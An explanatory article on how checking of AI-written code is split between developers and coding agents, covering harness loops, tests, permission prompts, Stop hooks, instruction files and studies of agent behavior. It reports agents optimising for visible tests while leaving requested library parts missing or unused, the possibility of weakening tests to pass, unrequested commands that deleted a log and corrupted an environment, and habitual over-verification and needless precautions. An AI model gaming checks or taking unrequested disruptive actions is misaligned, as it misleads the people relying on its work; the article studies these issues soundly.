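# Who checks the code: how oversight tasks are divided between users and AI coding agents

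## What has to be checked when an AI agent writes code?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it judges the task finished. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Earlier assistants only suggested code, and the programmer had to paste it into the project, run it and paste any error message back. A coding agent does all of this itself. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison defines coding agents as agents that can both write and execute code. Because they can execute code, they can also test it and so take over some of the checking that programmers used to do. A check here is any step meant to reveal whether the code or an action is wrong, whoever performs it.

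### One session, from request to acceptance

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Everything else depends on the harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and permission rules. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness extracts it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. According to Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's harness appends each result to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user instead of another tool request.

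In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when the model itself judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and nothing in this mechanism establishes that the work is right.

Suppose the developer of an online shop with customers in many countries asks a coding agent, in one sentence, to add discount codes that expire at midnight in the customer's time zone. The agent first searches the project for the checkout code, the database tables that hold customers and orders, and any existing tests. It may then write a plan, and in some harnesses the developer can insist on approving the plan before the agent edits anything. The agent then adds a field for the expiry date, a function that compares that date with the current time, and a box on the checkout page. It runs commands to try the result, finds that two tests fail, changes the code and reruns the tests. Finally,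 it reports that discount codes now work and all tests pass. The developer reads the report, perhaps looks at the changed lines or tries a code in the browser, and accepts the work or sends it back.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but warns that these phases blend together. In its example of a request to fix failing tests, the agent starts by running the tests, then reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

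### Four questions inside "oversight"

"Overseeing an agent" often refers to several things at once. Separating them into four questions helps because a change can do well on one and badly on another, and because different people or programs can answer them.

*Does the code work?* The usual check is a test, a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for the shop might create an expired discount code, apply it to an order, and confirm that the checkout refuses it. Developers also build the project (turn the source code into a program that runs) and use linters, which flag suspicious code without running it. Anthropic tells its users that a check can be anything that returns a signal the agent can read, including a browser screenshot compared with a design. Because the signal is mechanical, the developer, the agent, or a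 server that tests every new version can collect it.

Choosing test inputs takes more thought because of edge cases, which are unusual but possible inputs or situations in which code that normally works may fail. Expiry times have many. For example, a customer may press "pay" at 23:59 and the bank may confirm at 00:01, or a guest may check out without an account, so the shop has no time zone on file. In a few countries the clocks go forward at midnight, so 00:00 doesn't occur on one night of the year. Tests that only use noon on an ordinary Tuesday will pass whether or not the code handles these cases correctly.

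*Is it what the user wanted?* A discount code that is valid until 31 March could expire as that day begins or as it ends. The customer's time zone could be the one set in the browser, the one at the delivery address, or the one in the account. If the code expires at the end of the day in each customer's time zone, a customer in Auckland loses it 20 hours before a customer in Los Angeles does. The shop may want that, or may never have thought about it. A test can't determine what the shop wants, because whoever writes the test must already have picked an answer.

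*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for designing coding agents around their users, calls this problem task alignment. It expresses task alignment as sim(z_H, z_C), the similarity between the specification z_H that the human intends and the specification z_C that the agent infers from the request. z_H is hard to determine because it is in the user's head and often half-formed. A shop owner who has never considered daylight saving, for example, has no intention about it for the agent to match. The usual check is therefore to ask the user before the work starts or to have the user try the finished feature. An agent can raise the question about midnight, but only the developer or someone else who speaks for the shop can answer it.

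Whether the agent raises it depends partly on its instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers developers sample wording under which the model stops to ask only if the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks the work, the user has a decision to resolve, or the next action is irreversible or destructive. Other sample wording has the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. Either wording could apply to "midnight", because the code is easy to change later but the shop can't easily take back a discount that it has wrongly refused or granted. If the agent assumes the end of the day in the browser's time zone and says so in its report, the developer still has to read that assumption and agree with it.

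*May the agent take this action?* An agent's actions could do harm even if every line of its new code is correct. For example, it may try to alter the shop's live database to store expiry dates, or email real customers to test the announcement. The usual check is a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Rules written in advance can replace the prompt for particular commands, a sandbox can restrict which files and network connections the agent reaches, and in some products a second model approves or blocks actions.

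The timing of a check matters more for an agent's actions than for tests. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic points out that these copies can't reverse actions that affect remote systems, such as databases and deployments. Checking those actions afterwards can only reveal the damage.

*Should the change be accepted?* The usual check is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the changed lines before they become part of the project. Much of it happens in a pull request, a proposal on a site such as GitHub to merge a set of changes into the project's shared version. Reviewers comment there, a server can run the tests, and someone with the authority merges or declines the change. Reviewers look for bugs and for faults that no test measures, such as code that duplicates what the team already has or that nobody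 will understand in a year. The reviewer can be the developer, a colleague or another agent. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends having Codex review its own changes for bugs and risky patterns before the user accepts them.

Wang and colleagues account for reviewers' mistakes by defining verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's verdict on the agent's output and the true verdict. By this definition, a correct change can still be hard to verify, for instance because it is long or because the reviewer doesn't program.

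### The checks that the discount codes need

The one-sentence request from the shop calls for at least the following checks.

| Check | Question it answers | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which midnight ends the offer and which time zone counts | Is it what the user wanted? | The agent can ask; the developer or shop owner must answer |
| Run the existing tests to see whether checkout still works | Does the code work? | Agent, developer or server |
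| Write and run new tests for valid, expired and misspelt codes | Does the code work? | Agent or developer |
| Try the edge cases: payment across midnight, clock changes, guests with no known time zone | Does the code work? | Agent or developer |
| Confirm that invoices and refunds still show the right price | Does the code work? | Agent or developer |
| Approve any change to the live database | May the agent take this action? | Developer, or a rule or program that the developer has put in charge |
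| Keep trial emails and payments away from real customers | May the agent take this action? | Developer, sandbox or permission rule |
| Use a code in a browser set to another time zone | Is it what the user wanted? | Developer or shop owner |
| Read the changed lines | Should the change be accepted? | Developer, colleague or another agent |
| Decide whether to merge | Should the change be accepted? | Developer or whoever is in charge of the project |

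The rows affect one another. A reviewer might notice that a customer can extend an offer by several hours by changing the time zone on a laptop. Whether that is a fault depends on what the shop wanted, so the shop owner has to decide. If the owner objects, the agent has to change the code to take the time zone from the delivery address, and most of the tests need rewriting.

### Three ways a check comes about

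A user can ask the agent to run a check. Willison begins sessions on existing projects with the request "First run the tests", which is also the title of his guide. This makes the agent find out that tests exist and how to run them, and in his experience it will then almost certainly run them again later. The shop's developer could make the same request, or could also ask the agent to try a payment that crosses midnight.

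A standing instruction or the harness can also require a check. Many projects contain an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads in every session. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents, and its short sample file includes the command that runs the tests. Such a file can also set out what needs to be true before a change is complete, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. The shop's file might have just one line about this, "Run all tests before finishing." The harness also supplies instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* reproduces a prompt for an earlier model that tells the agent to "plan, implement, test, and refine" without waiting for further requests. Some harnesses can also run a check themselves, using a script that starts when the agent tries to stop, so the check happens whatever the model does.

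The agent can also run an unprompted check, one that neither the user's request nor a standing instruction asked for. Anthropic, which sells Claude Opus 5, claims in *Prompting Claude Opus 5* that the model verifies its own work without being told to.

All three appear in one line of the sample coding instructions for GPT-6.2, where OpenAI tells the model to skip new tests unless the user requested them, the project requires them, or they are needed to catch a specific fault that the existing tests would miss. The last condition leaves the decision to the model, but within a standing instruction. The boundary between the developer's instructions and the model's judgment can therefore blur, since the developer has told the model when to write a test without ordering any particular one.

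A colleague who sees only a log in which the agent ran the test suite and every test passed can't tell whether the developer asked for the tests, AGENTS.md required them, or the agent ran them on its own. To narrow it down, the colleague would need everything the model received, and the developer's message is only a small part of that. Codex, for example, gathers AGENTS.md files from the user's home folder as well as from the project, so a line the developer wrote months ago for some other purpose may have prompted the agent to run the tests. Willison observes that the harness's system prompt is not shown to the user. Claude Code also adds reminders during the session, and Anthropic warns users that these may explain why the agent follows a rule they never wrote.

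Even the complete prompt does not always show why an agent ran the tests, because a model that was told to run them might have done so anyway. There are also weaker influences than instructions, and Willison expects the mere presence of a test suite to push an agent towards testing its changes. To find out whether an instruction made the difference, someone has to give the agent the same task several times with the instruction and several times without it.

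The reason a check runs can also change while the log stays the same. Claude Code's system prompt used to contain detailed directions for verification and code review. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that it moved them into skills, which are packages of instructions that the model loads when it selects them, and that it cut more than 80% of the system prompt for its newer models. A user who saw tests run before and after that change would have had no reason to notice it. Tests that run only because the current model tends to run them may stop with the next model, whereas a developer who has put the instruction in AGENTS.md can read it, edit it and keep it when switching to another agent.

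## Which checks do agents now run without being asked?

The checks that coding agents most plausibly start on their own today are running a project's existing tests and reviewing finished work, but the evidence is uneven. When researchers watched developers work with an agent in early 2025, the developers still asked for tests or ran them by hand. For later models, the main evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, writing about their own products. One experiment from outside these companies counted how often six models ran the software they had just built, but all six models are now old.

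### What developers asked for in early 2025

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 professional developers at Microsoft as each worked with an agent for about an hour. The developers chose 33 open issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from open-source projects they had already contributed to. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and thought aloud while they worked. The researchers used the recordings to classify what the developers requested in each of the 269 prompts and what they did by hand.

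Half of the prompts asked for code changes, 27% asked for an explanation of existing code, 16% asked the agent to run tests, and 11% asked it to explain its own changes. A prompt could fall into more than one group. Because developers sent about eight prompts per issue, the 16% still amounts to roughly 43 requests for tests, or 1.3 per issue, so many developers may have asked once and then moved on.

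Participants also debugged or tested by hand in 21 of the 33 issues, for example by running tests or reading execution logs. They wrote code by hand in only 14 issues, and in 10 of those they only edited the agent's suggestions. The researchers had told them to try to use the AI for everything, so developers without that instruction would probably have tested more by hand.

Kumar and colleagues connect this division of work to how participants saw the agent. In a questionnaire after the session, participants rated it highly as a content generator and reference guide, but not as a reviewer. The division was also practical, since when a bug affected the screen layout, looking at the screen was easier than uploading an image for the agent to interpret. One participant called the agent "not too great or useful" at debugging and at turning a reproduced bug into a test.

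The agent ran terminal commands after 10% of the prompts that hadn't requested any. Some of these commands were tests, but the paper doesn't count them separately, so it gives no rate of unprompted checks for 2025. The unrequested commands it describes didn't always help the developer. One participant was reading a test log when the agent started new tests, which deleted the log. Another abandoned an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the working environment.

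Participants were nearly three times as likely to stop the agent early when its response included any such commands (61% versus 21%), which the researchers take as further evidence against them. These figures can't be plain stopping rates, because both are higher than the 11% of all prompts on which the paper reports early stops. Participants also stopped the agent more often when it took more than three actions, so they may have disliked long runs as much as commands.

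Most participants were new to Cursor, and all worked for a company that was promoting AI products. The study is still a useful starting point because it records what people asked for when they had an agent that could run tests but little habit of relying on it.

### What the makers' guides tell users to ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guides for developers who use their models, often a separate one for each new release. The guides show what each company thinks users still need to request and what they can now leave out. Both companies have an interest in making their models look capable. They rarely date the guides, so the account below mostly follows the order in which the models were released.

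In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic leaves users to arrange the checks. For long tasks, it advises them to have the model write tests before it starts work and record their status in a structured file. When a new session resumes the work, the user can tell the model to run a basic integration test, which tries several parts of the program together, before it adds features. Anthropic also tells users to supply verification tools such as Playwright, which operates a web browser.

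Even these models did some checking without a request. Anthropic says they may create extra files for testing and iteration, particularly Python scripts, and it offers wording to make them delete the files afterwards. But it warns that customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" may have to ask for this more explicitly, because it trained Claude 4 to follow instructions more precisely. Although that warning isn't specifically about checks, it shows that a newer model can do less on its own initiative than the one it replaces.

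OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 divides the work differently, in that the user still decides what counts as finished but has less need to prescribe each step. OpenAI describes the model as better suited to complex coding tasks that require verification, but still tells developers to be explicit about test expectations and acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, which often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track.

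By July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team were recommending that users tell Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, to use its own judgment about when to write tests (Willison, 2026). They thought this was better than giving it a rule, such as writing automated tests for larger features but not for small changes to wording or design.

Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that Claude Opus 5 checks its work without being asked. In its guide, Anthropic therefore tells developers to delete instructions that ask for a final verification step or for a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts) to verify the result, along with separate verification steps built into a harness for older models. Anthropic says these lead to over-verification, which is checking that takes time and money without improving the result. It claims that removing the instructions saves tokens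 (the units of text that a model processes) "with no loss in quality". The guide has no figures for this and doesn't specify which checks the model runs, so "verifies" could mean running a full test suite or rereading a few lines.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* is more specific about tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that family, tends to test coding work thoroughly before finishing a task, and that on small tasks the tests can be broader than the change requires. In the online shop from the previous section, the agent might run every checkout test after correcting a spelling mistake in "Your code has expired." The statement is more credible than plain praise because OpenAI has little reason to invent a habit that wastes its customers' money, but OpenAI doesn't quantify the tendency.

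For GPT-6.2, OpenAI partly reverses its advice and tells developers to ask the model to verify that it has completed the requested work. It adds that a higher reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons, can help the model persist through its final checks. But the guide's sample coding instructions tell the model to skip most new tests, as the previous section described.

Asking an agent to verify completion is consistent with restricting new tests. Verifying completion means checking that every part of the request is done. Suppose the shop had also wanted the expiry date in its confirmation email. An agent could forget to add it and still pass every existing test. A new test stays in the project after the session, and the team has to maintain it. The sample instructions also tell the model to verify that the outcome works as the user intends, which it can do by trying the feature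 without adding test files.

The guides don't establish whether GPT-6.2 checks less by default than GPT-6. OpenAI presents its sample prompts as a response to behavior it has seen in the GPT-6.2 models. This suggests that the models sometimes stopped before finishing their work and sometimes wrote unnecessary tests, but the prompts don't show how often either happened. OpenAI no longer lists thorough testing among Astra's tendencies, possibly because the behavior changed or because other changes mattered more to developers.

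The overview of models at the start of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "verification on coding tasks" among the differences between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5. It doesn't indicate whether the newer models verify more or less. The entry for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention verification, so Opus 5.5 may behave like Opus 5 in this respect.

Users may also misjudge a change because models differ in how much they report. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as quick to announce what it is about to do. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model writes fewer updates during long runs and that its final message may cover only the last step. Someone who switches from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 could see fewer mentions of tests even if the agent runs just as many.

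In its general advice for Claude Code, Anthropic still tells users to give the agent a check it can run. Otherwise the agent stops when the work looks done, and "you become the verification loop". This is consistent with the advice for Opus 5, because an agent that tests its work unprompted still needs something to test it with. The shop's developer may no longer have to write "run the tests", but somebody must still provide useful tests and a copy of the shop where trial payments are harmless.

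### How often agents ran their own programs

The guides describe tendencies, whereas Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, counted what six models did. The experiment was designed mainly to compare five ways of writing a software specification. Each model built the same task-management web service 15 times, three times from each kind of specification. Every trial began in an empty folder, with the same implementation prompt and five tools, one of which ran commands.

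The harness recorded two kinds of check. One was running the TypeScript compiler, which in this setup looked for errors without executing the code. The other was running a demonstration script that tested the finished service from end to end. The table below also includes the average quality score for the resulting code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code from all six models, including its own.

| Model | Compiler runs per trial | Trials in which the agent ran the demo | Average quality score (out of 10) |
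|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 0% | 6.35 |

Agents differ widely in the checks they run. Sonnet 4.6 ran its demo in all 15 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Canedo says Flash stopped without compiling or testing, but the paper's own table lists about two compiler runs per trial. The compiler can miss faults that appear only when the program runs, so code that Flash compiled could still fail at the first request.

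Canedo reads the demo rates as falling steadily as capability falls, and proposes the rate as a proxy for capability. The quality scores support this only loosely. Haiku 4.5 ran its demo much more often than GPT-5 but its code scored lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran its demo more often than Flash but also scored lower. The rates match the models' makers more closely than their scores. Both Anthropic models ran their demos more often than both OpenAI models, which ran theirs more often than both Google models. Within each company, the larger model ran its demo more often than the smaller one.

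These rates may not measure unprompted checking. Canedo says that in each trial the agent writes files, compiles, fixes errors, runs demos and signals completion, but the paper doesn't include the implementation prompt. If the prompt asked for a demo run, the table shows how often each model followed that instruction, rather than how often it chose to check. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents run existing tests, since an empty folder has none.

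All six models have successors. Anthropic still lists Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as current models but has since released Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, and Google has moved on from Gemini 2.5. The zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 100% for Sonnet 4.6 therefore don't show how Google's current agents or Sonnet 5.5 behave.

### Which checks have moved

Taken check by check, the evidence of a move is strongest for tests and weakest for edge cases.

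| Kind of check | Early 2025 | More recent models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing tests | Requested, or done by hand | Probably unprompted | Kumar and colleagues found that 16% of prompts sought test runs; OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra thorough in testing |
| Writing new tests | Often requested | Unprompted in some models, and sometimes more than the task needs | OpenAI reports overly broad tests on small tasks; OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-6.2 skip most new ones |
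| Trying edge cases | No separate count | Unclear | The guides to Opus 5, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 don't name this as a default |
| Compiling and running the program | Some uninvited commands, purpose not counted | Common in some models, but possibly requested | Canedo found demo runs in 0% to 100% of trials, depending on the model |
| Visual inspection | Often done by hand | Still partly on request, and dependent on tools | OpenAI tells GPT-6.2 users to ask the model to render its work and refine it |
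| Self-review | Rarely requested | Unprompted in Opus 5, according to its maker; still requested for GPT-6.2 | Anthropic claims self-correction without prompting; OpenAI advises asking for a completion check |

The "probably" in the first row is based on the makers' own descriptions. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra refers to testing in general, and an agent that tests thoroughly will presumably run a project's test suite if there is one. But neither company reports how often its current models do so without instructions in the prompt, the instruction files or the harness.

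The role of new tests is less settled because the makers no longer treat more tests as better. OpenAI wants GPT-6.2 to add one only under certain conditions, and the Claude Code team would let Fable decide. An agent that finishes a task without writing a test may have overlooked the need for one, or may have correctly judged that the existing tests were enough. The number of new tests in a session is therefore a poor measure of how much checking the agent has taken over.

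Testing edge cases helps most when the user hasn't thought of them. The broader tests that OpenAI describes might include edge cases, such as a payment that crosses midnight, or might just repeat an ordinary purchase with ten other products. One developer in the 2025 study asked the agent open questions, such as whether a change could have negative consequences, and the agent found further problems in the code that the developer hadn't known about. Because the developer prompted this search, it isn't evidence that the agent would have looked on its own.

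Visual inspection depends more on tools than the other checks do. An agent without a browser can't see that a discount box covers the "pay" button on a small phone. In 2025, Anthropic recommended browser and computer-use tools for testing interfaces, and it still says that Opus 5's vision performance is strongest when the model has tools for analyzing and cropping images and visually verifying its work. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-6.2 starts with a reference image. The user then asks the model to build the design, render it and refine it against the reference. In these guides, the companies explain how to make visual checks work well, but they don't claim that the model will open a browser after every change to a page.

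Anthropic and OpenAI currently give different advice on self-review. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 not to write "double-check your answer", since the model already catches and fixes its own mistakes, while OpenAI recommends asking GPT-6.2 to go over the request before it finishes. The models may differ, or the companies may mean different things by review. Anthropic's advice is mainly about correcting errors, and OpenAI's about completing everything the user asked for.

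### Does the habit come from training or from the harness?

Some of this checking has certainly come from the harness. Claude Code's older system prompt included directions for verification, so a test run under it wasn't unprompted in the sense used here, even if the user hadn't mentioned testing.

Anthropic's later cuts to the Claude Code prompt are some evidence that newer models depend less on such instructions. Anthropic says it had overconstrained the agent with strict rules that guarded against the worst mistakes of older models. These rules were sometimes wrong for a particular request and could conflict with what users wrote. After the cuts, Anthropic saw "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. This could be because the models check their work anyway, or because they write better code at the first attempt and need fewer checks. The article doesn't report whether the number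 of test runs changed, and the agent can still use the verification instructions as a skill.

The guide to Opus 5 is more directly about the model itself. Anthropic wrote it both for developers who build their own harnesses and for those who use Claude Code, and its claim about unprompted verification isn't limited to either group. If the claim is right, the behavior doesn't depend on Claude Code's prompt.

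Canedo's experiment gives better evidence for a weaker conclusion, that the model affects whether an agent runs its demo. All six models had the same tools and the same implementation prompt, but one ran its demo every time and another never did, so the harness alone can't explain the difference. This holds whether or not the prompt asked for a demo. The difference might come from a trained habit of checking, a greater readiness to follow instructions, or more persistence. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after an average of 12.5 of 50 possible turns, and an agent that stops early has less opportunity to check anything.

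Explanations of how training might produce the habit of running checks unasked are mostly supposition. One plausible explanation is that companies train coding models on tasks where success is measured by automated tests. A model that ran tests and fixed failures before finishing would succeed more often, so training would strengthen that behavior. None of the guides describes such a process. The Claude 4 guide mentions training for more precise instruction following, which could just as well make a model wait to be told to run checks.

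Forgotten lines in instruction files may also matter more with newer models. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to text in skills and in files such as AGENTS.md, and strongly recommends that developers audit those files. Some of Astra's thorough testing could therefore come from a single line that an older model tended to ignore.

Running the same task with and without each instruction, as suggested in the previous section, could separate these influences in current models. Canedo has published the harness and all the session transcripts. These would be a place to start, and they may also show whether the agents in that study had been told to run the demo.

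## How can users require, limit or replace an agent's checks?

Users can ask for a check in the request, write it into an instruction file, set a completion condition, add a script that runs before the agent can stop, or keep some tests out of the agent's reach. Each control leaves the agent less discretion than the one before. But a strict check that measures too little can lead an agent to neglect the rest of the request, and checks that repeat what the agent already does waste time and money.

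| Control | Who decides that the check passed | Can the agent skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the request | The agent | Yes |
| Line in an instruction file | The agent | Yes, and a long file makes this more likely |
| Completion condition | A second model that reads the conversation | Not by merely claiming success, but the second model sees only what the conversation contains |
| Script that runs before the agent may stop | The script | No, although the harness may eventually let the agent stop with the check still failing |
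| Tests outside the agent's reach | A server or a person | No |

### Asking in words

Current models mostly follow a precise request about checks. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 small tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. In one version of each task, the instruction stated how much checking to do, such as running one named test once. The DeepSeek model departed from the instruction in 21.4% of runs, and the other three in 2.6% to 5.7%. The researchers also placed the models in half-finished sessions where a required check had not yet been run, and no model submitted the work without running it. An agent could still stop following an instruction during a much longer session.

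A line in an instruction file saves the user from repeating the request, but it is no more binding than the request itself. Anthropic calls such lines advisory and warns that Claude ignores parts of a file that is too long. It advises users to cut any line whose removal wouldn't cause mistakes.

These files lead agents to test more, but they don't clearly improve the code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with and without instruction files, including on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents generally followed the files and tested more, and costs rose by over 20% on average. Developer-written files improved success by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now old.

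*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, although an effect of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points remains possible. Most failures came from badly implemented features, which more knowledge of the project wouldn't have fixed. Both studies tested whole files, so they don't show the value of a single line about tests.

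### Letting something else decide when to stop

In Claude Code, a user can type /goal followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which judges whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent starts another turn and receives the model's reason as guidance. The goal ends when the model judges the condition met or impossible. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code returns control to the user with the goal still unmet.

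The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic tells users to choose a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate, name the command that proves it, and list anything that must not change, such as other test files. This stops an agent from finishing just by claiming success, but the evaluator still depends on the agent's evidence. If the shop's agent ran only a few of the checkout tests and reported that everything passed, the evaluator would have to detect from the command that most of the tests had not been run.

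A hook is a script or other handler that the harness runs at a set point in the session. A Stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish. If it runs the test suite, it can block the agent from finishing when tests fail, without a model having to judge the results. The agent can't skip the hook, but it can still finish with failing tests, because Claude Code ends the turn after the hook has blocked the agent eight times in a row. A user who returns to a finished session therefore still needs to look at the last result.

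According to Anthropic, hooks can also send a question to a model or start a subagent that inspects the files. This is useful for conditions that a script can't test, such as whether an error message would make sense to a customer, but the result again depends on a model's judgment. Users can switch off their own hooks, but a company's administrators can install hooks that developers can't disable through their own settings.

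A script is only as independent as the tests it runs. The tests are usually stored in the project, so an agent that is allowed to edit them could pass by weakening one. The developer can use permission rules to block edits to existing tests.

Some evidence supports placing the check at the end. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) includes a preliminary study in which a model scored an agent's proposed actions before the agent carried them out. The agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost when the model scored every action, and 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost when the model scored only the closing steps (4% of the total). Scoring actions differs from running tests, so the result may not apply to Stop hooks.

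### When visible tests replace the request

The strongest control is to keep tests where the agent can't access them, but hiding only the test code isn't enough. In an experiment at Microsoft, agents that could see only the names and results of 222 tests still began trying to pass the tests instead of doing what was requested.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of interface components. The original used React, a framework for building web pages, and the agent had to reproduce its behavior in another framework, Angular, as a library of components that programmers could use in their own applications. A set of 222 browser tests measured whether the new table behaved like the original. The agent ran nine times with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine times with GPT-5.5.

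In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them any number of times and see which ones passed, but it couldn't read their code. For six of those 12, the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The instructions for the remaining six left out this warning and some other guidance.

Browser tests need a page to act on, so an agent that used them also had to build a small demo application around the library. The agent could put the tested behavior either in the library or directly in the demo. The researchers checked whether each library had code for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, and whether the demo used the library's code for them.

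| Model and access to tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a missing or unused library part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 3 | 165–189 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 3 | 148–173 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access | 6 | 222 in every run | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, access | 6 | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 5 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With access, all but one run scored nearly perfectly. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, in which the agent never ran the tests. Even with access, seven of the 12 libraries had at least one part that was missing or that the demo never used.

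The researchers confirmed their findings by disabling library code. When they disabled the library's resizing code in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run whose demo did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The request had two requirements: the table had to behave like the original, and other programmers had to be able to reuse its parts. The tests covered only the first. Each test run showed the agent which behaviors were still wrong, but not that part of the library was unused. Passing the tests had become the agent's working goal, so it could stop once it had fixed every failure in the demo, even though the written request still included reuse.

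The warning that the tests were not the goal helped in only some runs. With the warning, Claude kept all four parts in use in all three runs, while GPT-5.5 left three parts unused in both runs in which it used the tests. Access to the tests also seems to have displaced other checking. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access to the tests, but none in the runs with access.

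A completion condition or Stop hook can have the same effect, since either one lets the agent finish once the stated check passes. Making the condition or hook stricter enforces only the part of the request that the check measures.

The experiment covers one task and two models that have since been replaced, with three runs for each combination of model and instructions. The need for a demo may also have made the substitution unusually easy. The visible tests did help. Runs without them each missed between 33 and 74 behaviors, and four of the Claude runs had both a perfect score and a library whose four inspected parts were all in use. Withholding every test would lose this benefit.

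Crosley, in *The Check Becomes the Spec*, recommends withholding only some of the tests. He lets his agents work against most of them and runs the rest once the agents have finished. He also tries the finished library as an outside programmer would, without the demo. His advice comes from his own practice, and he gives no measurements. If the developer keeps sending failures from the withheld tests back to the agent, those tests gradually become visible too, since test names and results were enough to steer the work in the Microsoft experiment.

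### Over-verification and old instructions

Instructions written for an older model can cause a newer one to over-verify. Suppose a team added "Include a final verification step" because its model often skipped testing. A newer model that already runs the tests after its last edit may treat that line as a request for an additional check, and run the tests again or start a subagent to do so.

Anthropic gives no data for its claim that Opus 5 loses no quality without such instructions. Its removal of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt is closer to a test, and it reports no measurable loss on coding evaluations. But it doesn't name the evaluations, give the scores, or state the smallest loss they could have detected. Anthropic also cut much more than the checking instructions, including rules about code comments and repeated directions for using tools, and the agent can still load the verification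 instructions as a skill. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer deletes a verification rule without replacing it.

Independent measurements support part of the claim. Luo and colleagues ran a second version of their tasks without telling the models how much to check. GPT-6.1 Sol checked more than the researchers considered necessary in 64.0% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 78.5%, GLM-5.3 in 82.6% and the DeepSeek model in 97.9%. The extra checks included repeating a test that had already passed and running tests unrelated to the task. Runs with extra checks succeeded about as often as the others, but took roughly one and a half times as long in comparisons of the same model on the same task.

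These rates reflect a strict standard, since many developers would welcome one full test run. Nearly every run also succeeded, so the extra checks had almost nothing to catch. Still, the experiment independently supports the makers' descriptions of models that check a lot by default.

Models also take precautions that the task shows to be unnecessary. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) is a benchmark of such situations, drawn from 18,922 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Luo and colleagues report that leading models took the unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs.

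Luo and colleagues also explain why training may fail to remove the habit. Once the requested test has passed, an agent can submit its work or run the test again, and either choice succeeds with the same probability, c. Training that rewards only success adjusts the model in proportion to Σ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s,a), summed over the possible actions a. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model chooses action a in situation s, ∇ is the change in that probability as the model's parameters change, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward. If Q is c for every action, the sum is c times the change in the total probability, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The training therefore neither encourages nor discourages the extra test. The argument doesn't hold if the reward also depends on time or cost.

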